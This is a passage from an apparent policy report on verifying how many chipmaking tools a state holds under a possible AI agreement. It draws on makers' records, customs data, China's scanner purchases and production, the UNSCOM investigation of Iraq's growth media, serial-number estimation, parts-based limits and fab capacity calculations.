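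Scrapping is the hardest part of the ledger to verify. Foreign makers hold the evidence for imports, and inspectors can ask the foreign buyer about a re-export, but the evidence for scrapping is usually inside the declaring state. That state gains by exaggerating the number, because each tool falsely reported as scrapped lowers the expected total by one. Acceptable proof of scrapping might be the tool's numbered frame, or a maker's record that it took back the main modules.

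How far back the ledger must go depends on the type of tool. Immersion scanners came into commercial use in the mid-2000s, according to CSIS, so a ledger of immersion and EUV scanners must cover about twenty years. Etching and deposition machines go back much further.

### Who holds which record

No single record follows a tool through its whole life.

| Record | Who holds it | How far back it goes | What it misses |
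|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment and serial-number files | Toolmaker | Potentially to the first machine of a model, though old files may have gaps | Resale and moves after delivery |
| Installation and service logs | Toolmaker or service company | From installation until the maker stops servicing the tool | Stored tools, and tools that the owner's staff maintain |
| Remote diagnostics | Toolmaker, where the fab allows a connection | Only while the tool is connected | Disconnected tools |
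| Spare-parts orders | Toolmaker and parts suppliers | As far as their sales accounts | Copied parts, and parts taken from other tools |
| Export licences | Seller's government | To the date when that sale first needed a licence | Unlicensed sales, and whether a licensed tool was shipped |
| Customs data | Governments at both ends | Under the current product heading, to 2007 | Usually the serial number, and all moves inside the country |

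The makers' shipment files are the best starting point because they identify individual machines. Installation logs add the building where engineers set up each machine, which a shipment file may not show if it lists the buyer's head office as the address. A tool with a shipment record but no installation record may still be in its crate. This could be common in China, where, according to CSIS, chip companies bought equipment as fast as they could before the controls they expected took effect.

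Service logs can show that a machine was still in place years after delivery. ASML's annual report for 2024 highlights seven repair centres, one of them in Beijing. The Beijing centre's files would be useful to inspectors, though the House Select Committee on the CCP objects to the centre because it helps keep Chinese fabs running. Service records are probably thinnest for the most important fabs. Since October 2022, US rules have barred Americans from servicing tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips unless they have a licence, so American toolmakers' logs for those fabs may stop soon after that date.

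Remote diagnostics could provide more recent evidence, since a connected tool sends its maker data about its condition. But the fab controls the connection, and a state hiding a tool would leave it disconnected. Spare parts are harder to do without. If a state declares 100 scanners of one model and buys enough of a wearing part for 120, inspectors would have reason to ask questions but not proof of hidden scanners, because its fabs might run their machines harder than others do or might be stockpiling parts in case a government cuts off supply.

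Export licences are of limited use for counting imported tools, because a licence permits a shipment but doesn't show that it took place. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to ship controlled items to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or to its restricted affiliates. The US government approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and 32 were still pending. Another maker filed 66 applications over a similar period, usually naming many SMIC affiliates in the same application, and received 39 approvals. The data that the committee received also did not specify the items, so an inspector can't turn the two makers' 149 approvals into a number of tools.

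Licence files also omit many sales, depending on the kind of export control. Allen and Goldston distinguish several kinds in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). A control on a listed type of tool should create a file for every sale of that type to the countries it covers, while a control on a named buyer creates files only for sales to that buyer. For example, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the US licence requirement for ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner, applied only to exports to a select set of advanced fabs, so other Chinese fabs could buy the same machine without a US licence.

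Most of these controls are also recent. Before October 2022, the main multilateral baseline was the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls. SEMI's *ESD Alliance 2026 Export Webinar* (2026), a briefing by the chip industry's trade association, describes Wassenaar's controls on chipmaking tools as "highly-targeted". The Dutch government did not restrict exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models until late 2023. For earlier deliveries, inspectors would depend mainly on records from the makers and customs services.

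Makers' records may also be incomplete. American export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, much less than the working life of a scanner. Makers have commercial reasons to keep serial-number files for longer, since they sell parts and upgrades for old machines, but an agreement should not assume that a complete file exists for a tool delivered in 2008.

### Comparing exports with imports

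Nearly all customs services classify goods with the same product codes, the Harmonized System. Since 2007 it has had a heading, 8486, for machines that make semiconductor wafers, chips and flat panel displays. Subheadings separate chipmaking machines from display-making machines and from parts, and many countries add finer categories. Many inspection machines fall under the headings for optical and measuring instruments, so a search of 8486 alone would miss much of what a company like KLA sells.

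Published trade statistics give value and weight, and sometimes the number of units, but not serial numbers. Two governments record the same trade independently, so inspectors can compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics.

Suppose country A reports exporting 50 scanners to country B for $2.00 billion, while B reports importing 46 for $1.88 billion. Import values, unlike export values, normally include freight and insurance, so B's figure should have been slightly higher, perhaps $2.04 billion. The $160 million shortfall is about the price of four machines. Two of them left A in December and reached B in January. The third went to a warehouse in a third country, which later reported it as a re-export. No country reported importing the fourth, so inspectors would ask the maker for its serial number and the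 freight company for its delivery receipt.

Most discrepancies of this kind have ordinary causes. An importer may record the country where a machine was made, while the exporter records only the next country it was shipped to. A scanner travels in many crates, and a customs officer may record some of them as parts. Statistics offices sometimes withhold detailed figures when a single company accounts for all the trade, which could easily happen with scanners. The underlying customs forms would be far more useful than the published totals, because they identify the sender, recipient and invoice.

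A match between export and import figures is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a tool can be missing from both. If a dealer in country A exported a scanner as "industrial machinery" and the buyer in country B imported it under the same description, the two countries' statistics for heading 8486, which covers chipmaking tools, would agree, but both would omit the scanner.

### Tool sales to China

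China is the obvious case to test such a ledger on because it buys so many foreign tools. The most detailed public figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, to which all five large makers supplied data for their 2022 to 2024 fiscal years. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 39 percent of the five companies' revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the share of 2024 revenue that came from China as up to 44 percent for TEL and 36 percent each for ASML and Applied Materials. Lam's share was about 42 percent. (This follows from two of the committee's figures: sales of $3.7 billion to one group of Chinese companies made up 25 percent of Lam's worldwide revenue and 59 percent of its Chinese revenue.)

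Machine counts are more useful for a ledger than sums of money. The committee reports China's share of ASML's lithography sales by number of units sold.

| Share of ASML's units sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, so 59 percent is about 247 machines. None were EUV scanners, because the Dutch government has not allowed their export to China. A team could trace the serial numbers of that many machines a year one by one, even for many years of sales. There are many more process tools, so tracing them would take far longer.

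The ASML figures also show that revenue is a poor basis for counting machines. China took 59 percent of the company's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36 percent of its revenue, because it bought cheaper models. An inspector who divided the revenue from China by an average price per machine would expect far too few machines. The $38 billion figure is even less suitable because it includes services as well as tools and adds up fiscal years that begin and end at different times.

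Sales also shifted between models as the rules changed. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Public figures for 2025 are less complete, but in the first quarter China accounted for 24 percent of ASML's revenue, close to the "bit over 25%" of system sales that its chief executive had expected for the year.

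All these numbers came from the toolmakers, and the committee states that its report assumes the material they provided is accurate. The committee did not investigate whether any sale was illegal. The report shows that toolmakers can produce several years of sales data by customer when a legislature presses them. Nobody has publicly compared such data with the machines in Chinese fabs.

### Iraq's bacterial growth media

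Sellers' records have exposed a false declaration before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq's first declarations, in April and May 1991, listed no biological facilities, materials or activities, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. That August Iraq admitted to military research at one site but denied producing any agent in bulk.

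Laboratories grow bacteria in nutrients called growth media. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a biological weapons plant needs tonnes. In late 1994, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*, UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state purchasing office had imported growth media. The commission reported in April 1995, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*, that the office had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which were still in storage, but some 17 tonnes were missing.

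Iraq said that the growth media were for hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted almost two centuries, and the maker guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally use packages of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil quickly after opening. The purchase left out the types that hospitals used most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

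Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, and nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, even though tonnes of the same media remained in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which undermined the claim of a single mistake.

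Foreign sellers supplied part of this evidence. UNMOVIC credits former suppliers with information on the growth media and specific types of production equipment. A potential supplier also confirmed that the same purchasing office had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, though Iraq flatly denied trying to do so.

In April 1995 UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of them. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme on 1 July but still denied having put any agent into weapons. UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' next *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), of October, that it strongly suspected Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and media consumption to account for the missing tonnes. On 17 August, ten days after the general who had run the weapons programmes left for Jordan, Iraq disclosed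 that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

How much the evidence about growth media contributed to Iraq's admissions is debatable. According to a US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 Senate report, Iraq admitted its programme only after UNSCOM confronted it with "irrefutable evidence" of excessive purchases. But Iraq also wanted relief from sanctions, and in May its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological issue if the prospects for relief improved. Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons after the general left. The missing media gave UNSCOM a discrepancy that Iraq could not explain, but Iraq probably stopped trying to explain it when it did for political reasons.

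Inspectors never fully accounted for Iraq's growth media. In 1996 Iraq destroyed about 28 tonnes of media and chemical ingredients under UNSCOM's supervision. In 2003, according to the Commonwealth Institute, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 2,160 kilograms of media.

A state can claim that it used up a powder or that a mob burned it, but a scanner leaves several tonnes of metal behind. The Iraqi imports looked suspicious at once because they far exceeded any hospital's needs, but ten extra scanners among the hundreds that China buys would look like ordinary trade. Only comparing serial numbers would reveal them.

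### How a tool drops out of the ledger

The second-hand market is probably the largest gap. When a fab closes or modernises, it may sell its old machines to a dealer, who can store them for years and then sell them to a buyer unknown to the maker. A multinational company can also move a tool between its fabs in different countries without selling it. For scanners, inspectors could close much of this gap by making the ledger global. They would establish the current location of every machine for which the three makers ever issued a serial number. If ASML sold a scanner to a fab in Taiwan in 2009 and the fab no longer has it, somebody must have bought or scrapped it. Tracing these machines would require help from fabs in countries outside the agreement, and inspectors would still be unable to trace some of them because the dealers had gone out of business.

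Transshipment can leave the wrong destination in the export record. Allen and Goldston report that before October 2022 Chinese companies obtained controlled American tools, components and spare parts without a licence through partners in other countries. A sales ledger would list a tool bought this way as a sale to the partner's country. Installation logs could show that the tool was in China if the maker's own engineers had set it up there, but not if the buyer had hired someone else.

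Front companies can defeat an export control on a named company. If they are inside the declaring state, though, they don't change the national total of imported tools, because each tool counts once whichever company bought it. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2023 and 2024 Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that came under restrictions later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was standing in for the first, although it doesn't claim that the sales were illegal. It also says that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, directs apparently independent fabs that buy foreign tools.

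Naming a false user or site makes a tool harder to find. Iraq bought a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, for its plant at Al Hakam. It falsified the end-user certificate, which tells the seller who will use the goods, by naming a different site and organisation. The seller's file would have led an inspector to the wrong building, but it would still have shown that Iraq owned a fermenter.

Owners can also move a tool after delivery. Iraq's Al Hakam plant received fermentation equipment from a veterinary vaccine company that had taken no direct part in weapons work. In June and July 1995, UNSCOM's inspectors caught Iraq moving and using four major items of chemical equipment that they had tagged, without their permission. American export law, as SEMI explains, treats a change of user or use within one country as a "transfer" that may need a licence, but customs officers don't see it.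 The House committee warns that fabs could be diverting NXT:1980i scanners from older chips to advanced ones, and wants location trackers in suitable tools and regular inspections by the toolmakers. Trackers fitted from now on would help little with machines delivered years ago. However, moving a tool doesn't remove it from the sellers' records, so a state that moved one to a secret fab would still have to explain the missing serial number.

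If an imported machine is missing, the state's easiest explanation is that it scrapped the machine. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its purchase of four filling machines, which can load bacterial agent into weapons, Iraq said that bombing had destroyed them, but it offered no scrap as evidence. It had earlier declared that it moved all equipment away from the site before the bombing began.

Iraq's missiles are a closer parallel, since inspectors could count them. In April 1995, the United Nations reported that UNSCOM had accounted for all 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. Six months later, the United Nations reported that Iraq had destroyed only 83 missiles by itself, not the 89 it had claimed. Iraq had inflated the figure to conceal that it was making its own engines. UNSCOM said it would have to re-examine all of Iraq's claims to have destroyed items on its own. Records can therefore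 account for every imported item and still be wrong if they include destruction that nobody witnessed.

A state could also import a tool in pieces. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so many of the pieces are on the market. Assembling a modern scanner from them would be extremely difficult, but rebuilding a damaged or supposedly scrapped one would be much easier. Inspectors could watch for this by tracking the parts with the fewest suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. If Zeiss had delivered more sets of optics for a scanner model than ASML had sold, either in scanners or as spares, inspectors would know that someone's figures, perhaps ASML's, were incomplete.

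### Whether sellers would share and buyers would trust

Toolmakers have good reasons to keep their customer files private. The files show which fabs are expanding and what they paid, which competitors would value. Sharing the files would also give inspectors evidence against the makers' customers, and Chinese customers provide 39 percent of their revenue. In February 2025 the House committee publicly criticised Lam for not disclosing information about its China sales (*Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). By October the committee reported that all five companies had cooperated, but it published many of the figures without saying which company they came from.

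Governments were slow to help inspectors in Iraq, although the Security Council had ordered the inspections. UNMOVIC (2005) found that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical items to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, and some of their governments were reluctant to discuss it. The United Nations (1999) recorded that UNSCOM was still waiting for replies from several governments, without which it could not verify what Iraq said it had bought abroad. Documents that UNSCOM obtained in August 1995 had already revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment alone. Inspectors of chipmaking tools would have far fewer companies to ask, and the sales were mostly legal, so sellers would have less to hide. For the same reason, a state is less likely to withhold shipping documents to protect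 its suppliers, as South Africa did for its uranium suppliers.

The system the UN designed to monitor Iraq's imports could be copied almost directly to track future sales of chipmaking tools. Iraq and the exporting government would each notify inspectors of every sale to Iraq of listed items with both civilian and military uses. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA would compare the notices, inspect goods on arrival and make unannounced visits to border posts. UNSCOM expected at most 2,000 shipments a year and planned a secure database because the information was commercially sensitive. The Security Council approved the system in 1996 in resolution 1051 (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq-Kuwait*). UNMOVIC (2006) judged that it had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert these goods to banned work. China's yearly purchases of scanners would fall well below 2,000 shipments,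 though its purchases of all process tools might not.

Iraq had little choice about any of this. UNMOVIC warns in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the inspectors' right to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be repeated in later inspections. A state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily would want protection against misuse of the sellers' data. China, for instance, might fear that a rival government would add invented serial numbers to the list and then demand to search sensitive buildings for machines that never existed. Inspectors could guard against this by accepting a serial number only with supporting evidence from someone other than the maker, such as a freight receipt, a customs form or a bank payment. They would need only the model, serial number, delivery date and destination from each maker, so prices and technical settings could stay private.

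If the declaring state saw the sellers' list first, it could declare only the tools on it. The state should therefore submit its declaration, and the sellers their lists, before either sees what the other has reported. Inspectors could hold both under seal and open them together. Neither side could then adjust its figures to match the other's, and honest mistakes by either would show up as differences to resolve.

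The same records would be less useful for checking the United States. American fabs import their scanners, so Dutch and Japanese records would cover those. But when Applied Materials, Lam or KLA sells a tool made in America to an American fab, the sale creates no customs record or export licence. For those tools, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on the books of companies under the jurisdiction of the government whose declaration they were checking.

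## Counting tools made at home

The number of tools made at home is the hardest part of the declaration to verify, because nobody outside the state has a full record of them. The large American toolmakers at least publish financial accounts. China's tools are harder to count because its newest scanner maker publishes nothing.

Import records also cover a shrinking share of China's chipmaking tools. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The domestic share passed 40 percent for etching and deposition but reached only 18 percent for lithography. The overall share will probably keep rising, because the government now expects fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment at home. Tom's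 Hardware reports that advanced production lines are temporarily exempt, mainly because of lithography.

### What China's toolmakers have delivered

Press reports conflict on how many immersion scanners China has built. On July 27, 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned to build about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. A day later, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, citing one source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) then described the first five machines as already delivered.

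In September the Financial Times reported that a different company, the Shanghai startup Yuliangsheng, would produce a higher number of machines, 12 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Potkin's source says Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, and the two companies share an address, so both reports may describe the same machines. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three scanners for testing by late 2025, though Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has officially confirmed this.

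If the reports describe some of the same machines, China could have as few as five home-built immersion scanners at the end of 2026. If they describe separate machines and the makers meet their targets, it could have 20. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 343 immersion scanners that ASML had supplied to China by early 2026, according to an American research centre cited in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). But an inspector could not use the press reports to decide whether a declaration of five was complete.

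Company announcements are no more reliable. In December 2023, a state-backed investor in Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established scanner maker, announced that SMEE had a scanner for 28-nanometre chips. The investor then removed the claim from its post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*. In 2026, SMEE reportedly said that its 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the final stage of customer testing.

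The best-documented Chinese scanner is a less advanced one. In December 2025 the government's procurement website announced that SMEE had won a ministry contract for a single machine at 109.99985 million yuan, about $15.5 million, according to TMTPost (2025). TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) reports that a Chinese trade site found the machine used 248-nanometre light and could print features no smaller than 110 nanometres. Some commentators had mistaken it for a 28-nanometre tool. The procurement notice is evidence that SMEE won the contract, but it doesn't show whether SMEE delivered the machine.

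State-affiliated buyers placed 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. That sum would buy fewer than eight machines at the price of SMEE's scanner, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much cheaper equipment, and the number of orders doesn't show how many machines were bought.

SMEE's account of its dry scanners, which print coarser patterns without the film of water, gives no total either. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that "multiple units" have supported the production of more than 10 million wafers and run more than 92 percent of the time. If a scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour, 10 million exposures take about 12 machine-years. That could mean four scanners working for three years, or many more scanners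 if each wafer was exposed several times.

Makers of process tools give much larger totals. Naura, China's biggest toolmaker, has delivered more than 1,000 physical vapour deposition machines, which deposit metal films, and more than 1,000 vertical furnaces, according to a broker's note on its annual report, *营收稳健高增承压，平台协同补短板筑壁垒* (2026). AMEC, which specialises in etching, counts chambers instead of machines. It claims more than 8,800 on over 220 production lines worldwide by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One machine can have several chambers. If the average is between two and six, AMEC has delivered between about 1,500 and 4,400 machines, some of them outside China.

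The only figures for SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, are for orders. Tom's Hardware puts these at more than 10 billion yuan by September 2025, six months after the company first showed about 30 tools at a trade fair. Evidence from buyers is also thin. TrendForce relays a report that Naura supplied more than 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. This share would be a useful cross-check if SMIC published the number of furnaces.

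### Rebuilding a factory's output from its files

Inspectors with access to the toolmakers could do much better than this. They could reconstruct past output by comparing files that different people kept for different purposes, as the IAEA did at South Africa's Y-Plant. Suppose a state declares that its only maker of immersion scanners built 20 of them before the declaration date.

Inspectors would start with the order book, since nearly every commercial machine begins as an order. It lists 24 orders, but customers cancelled three, so the factory should have built 21 machines. The register of serial numbers has only 20 entries. This could be a clerical error, so inspectors would next check the acceptance tests. A customer's engineers normally watch a new machine print test wafers before accepting it. The test file contains 22 passes, but one machine went back for repairs and passed twice,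 so 21 machines passed, matching the order book.

Payroll records give a rougher count. If workers in the assembly hall logged 190,000 hours and a scanner takes about 9,000 hours to assemble, the factory built about 21. But workers are slower on the first few machines, so any number from 18 to 22 would fit the same total. Payroll records are therefore better for detecting a second assembly hall than a single extra scanner.

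Tax and subsidy files are most useful together, because a company saves money by reporting fewer sales to the tax office but earns money by reporting more machines to a ministry that subsidises each one. Here the tax office has invoices for 20 scanners, the ministry has claims for 23, and the customers' purchase records and equipment registers list 20.

The factory probably built one machine that it tested but never sold. The machine may be in the maker's demonstration room, in which case a clerk who compiled the declaration from sales would have missed it. It may also be in an unlisted fab. Inspectors can ask for it by its order number and test date, and interview the engineers who signed the test report.

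### Estimating output from serial numbers

Inspectors who can't see the register of serial numbers, or don't trust it, can still estimate a factory's total output from the numbers on the machines they happen to find. Allied analysts used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production.

Suppose the factory numbers its machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and inspectors see a random selection of k machines, the highest of which is number m. They have not seen m − k of the numbers below m. These fall into k gaps, one below each number seen, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. The best guess is that a gap of about the same size lies above the highest number, which gives

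estimated total = m + m/k − 1

If inspectors see five scanners, numbered 4, 7, 11, 16 and 20, the estimated total is 20 + 20/5 − 1 = 23. The margin of error is wide. If the factory had built 35, the chance that five random machines would all be numbered 20 or below is just under 5 percent, so inspectors could rule out 35 or more with about 95 percent confidence, but not 34. Seeing 15 machines with the same highest number would narrow the margin considerably. The estimate would fall to 20.3, and inspectors could rule out 23 or more.

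A state can defeat this method by renumbering its machines. If the factory built 30 scanners and the state hid ten, workers could restamp the other 20 as numbers 1 to 20, and the estimate would be close to 20 no matter how many of them inspectors saw. Hiding the last ten machines built would give the same result without restamping, because the inspectors' sample would no longer be random. A maker can also prevent the estimate by using random codes instead of sequential numbers. If it skips blocks of numbers, the estimate will be too high, and inspectors will look for machines that never existed.

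Inspectors can expose renumbering most easily by reading other numbers on the same machine. The lens, the laser and the wafer stage each carry a number from their own maker, and workers who restamp the frame may not change those. Old test reports, software licences and insurance papers might also show the original number. Numbers found in places the state did not choose, such as a scrapyard or a foreign customer's fab, are stronger evidence than those found in a declared fab.

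### Counting the parts that are hard to replace

A factory can't build more scanners than it has lenses for. For any part that every machine needs, the number of machines is at most

(parts obtained − parts left over) / parts per machine

"Left over" means parts still in storage, fitted as replacements or provably destroyed. Inspectors can repeat the calculation for several parts, and the lowest result is the limit on how many tools could have been made. Example figures for the hypothetical factory follow.

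| Part | Obtained | Left over | Per machine | Most machines possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | 31 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Light source | 44 | 13 | 1 | 31 |
| Wafer stage | 72 | 10 | 2 | 31 |
| Set of control electronics | 38 | 9 | 1 | 29 |

The factory could have built at most 25 scanners. Inspectors know of 21, including the one that the maker tested but never sold, so they would ask what happened to the other four lenses. The limit of 25 is not evidence that four more scanners exist, and it holds only if the count of lenses obtained is complete.

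Lenses suit this purpose because they last for years, have few makers and are of little use elsewhere. Light sources contain parts that wear out, which makes it harder to tell whether a part is a replacement or meant for a new machine. Etching, deposition and EUV machines need vacuum pumps, but pumps are a poor basis for a limit because many other industries buy them. The same is true of general-purpose control electronics.

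Imported parts are the most useful to count because they leave foreign records even when the machine is made at home. Most components of China's new immersion scanners are Chinese, but a few critical ones come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which relays a report by The Information. Two foreign companies, Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer, dominate the market for light sources. Japanese export records might therefore give a tighter upper bound on the number of Chinese scanners than anything Aishengna has published.

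Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to the Financial Times, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, says her outlet could not independently verify the report. According to TrendForce, the newspaper's sources said such lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If all this is right, each lens came from an ASML scanner or ASML's stock of spares. Checking Zeiss's deliveries against ASML's machines and stores would then also limit the number of Chinese scanners that use them, because those scanners could contain no more lenses than the check did not account for.

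This limit will loosen as Chinese suppliers improve. Huawei's venture arm has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and in RSLaser, which has reportedly supplied light sources for SMEE's scanners. Once domestic lenses replace German ones, inspectors will have to count lenses using another Chinese company's records.

### Prototypes, rebuilt machines and upgrades

Some machines never appear in an order book, and China's EUV prototype is the most important example. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, by Jacobs, summarises a Reuters investigation which found that engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 in a guarded complex in Shenzhen, where it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.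 All of these details come from unnamed sources. In October 2026 a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

Other groups are building parts of such a machine. Landau Flint, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in 2026. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the company's staff expected series production to take another three to five years. The company lists a low-power model at more than 15 watts, and a team at Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600. A rule that covered only finished scanners would omit this equipment until someone assembled it. The declaration could instead include any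 assembly that can expose a wafer and every EUV light source above a set power.

The Shenzhen team took many components from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at auctions in China. Chinese fabs have also kept older ASML scanners running with outside engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware. Rebuilding makes a count by serial number unreliable. Suppose a fab strips three old scanners, shows inspectors the three numbered frames as proof of scrapping, and puts the best lens, stage and laser into a new frame. The ledger now shows three fewer machines, but the fab has a working scanner that nobody imported and no toolmaker sold. Because a frame alone doesn't prove that a scanner was scrapped, inspectors should also ask for its lens and stages.

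An upgrade can change how a machine must be declared without changing its serial number. Suppose the agreement requires a full entry for any scanner that can align one layer with the next to within 3 nanometres. If a fab buys new sensors and software that improve a scanner's alignment from 4 nanometres to 2.5, the scanner crosses the threshold but keeps its frame, its serial number and perhaps its model name. Inspectors would have to look for the upgrade in the maker's orders for upgrade kits and in the results of tests that engineers ran after installing them.

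### Whether a state could forge the records

A government willing to hide scanners could also order its companies to rewrite their records. In China, the state often owns or runs the bodies that keep these records. Aishengna's only two shareholders are state-owned, and the tax office, the ministries that pay subsidies and the procurement website all belong to the state. The six sets of records are therefore not six independent sources.

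Forging consistent records takes a lot of work. To erase one scanner, someone must delete the order, the test report and the invoice, and remove the machine from the customer's equipment register. Deleting the invoice leaves a tax payment and a bank transfer unexplained. The forger must also invent another destination for the lens maker's delivery and other work to account for the 9,000 hours spent on assembly. A state might manage this for three machines, but hiding 300 would involve dozens of companies, and the state would probably make mistakes. Any of several thousand employees could also reveal the forgery.

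The state also cannot alter some records. Naura is a listed company, and investors already hold copies of its accounts, including 大信会计师事务所's *北方华创科技集团股份有限公司审计报告* (2025), the outside auditor's report for 2024, so nobody can now quietly lower the revenue in them. However, the auditor vouches for the accounts only "in all material respects". Ten machines at an assumed price of 15 million yuan each would be 0.4 percent of Naura's 2025 revenue of 39.4 billion yuan, too little for an auditor to notice. Foreign customers hold records too. TSMC, which has its head office in Taiwan, has ordered etching machines from AMEC for its Nanjing fab, according to industry sources cited by TrendForce.

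The reply to the objection is therefore fairly strong for etching and deposition machines but weak for scanners, which matter more. Aishengna has no website, publishes no accounts and has no known foreign customers. A secret programme might not need to forge records, because it could keep its work out of ordinary files from the start. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that engineers on the EUV prototype worked under false names. Even an unaltered copy of the payroll would therefore mislead an inspector. But the engineers still needed parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, and those companies should have the machines' serial numbers on file.

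## Checking declared tools against chip output and supplies

A state can leave a scanner out of its sales and payroll records, but it gains little from the scanner until it uses it to make chips. Inspectors can therefore compare a fab's output with what its declared tools could have produced, which is a simple calculation for scanners. The IAEA's team did the same kind of capacity check on South Africa's Y-Plant.

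### How many scanners a fab needs

Each time a wafer goes through a scanner for an exposure counts as one pass. Multiplying wafers by passes gives the work to be done, and dividing by what one scanner can do in a month gives the number of scanners:

scanners needed = (wafers a month × scanner passes per wafer) / (wafers an hour × share of time in use × 730)

The 730 is the number of hours in an average month. A hypothetical fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month, each with 40 passes through an immersion scanner, needs 1.2 million passes a month. A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and works 80 percent of the time completes 116,800 passes a month, so the fab needs 10.3 scanners, or about 10. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

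| Change to the example | Scanners needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| In use 65 percent of the time | 12.6 |
| In use 90 percent of the time | 9.1 |
| 30 passes per wafer | 7.7 |
| 50 passes per wafer | 12.8 |
| 175 wafers an hour | 11.7 |
| 275 wafers an hour | 7.5 |

If the fab declares five scanners, it almost certainly has others. But if it declares ten and has twelve, inspectors who don't know how heavily the scanners are used can't show that the declaration is false, because uncertainty about use alone makes any number from about 9 to 13 plausible. The check can therefore miss one or two undeclared scanners per fab.

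Checking many fabs helps only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose inspectors check ten such fabs, and each estimate could be off by two scanners either way. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the total would be off by about six (2 × √10), and a state that hid one scanner in every fab, ten in all, might be caught. But if the inspectors used the same wrong figure across the country for the share of time scanners are in use, the errors would all go in the same direction and add up to 20 scanners.

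### Where the input values come from

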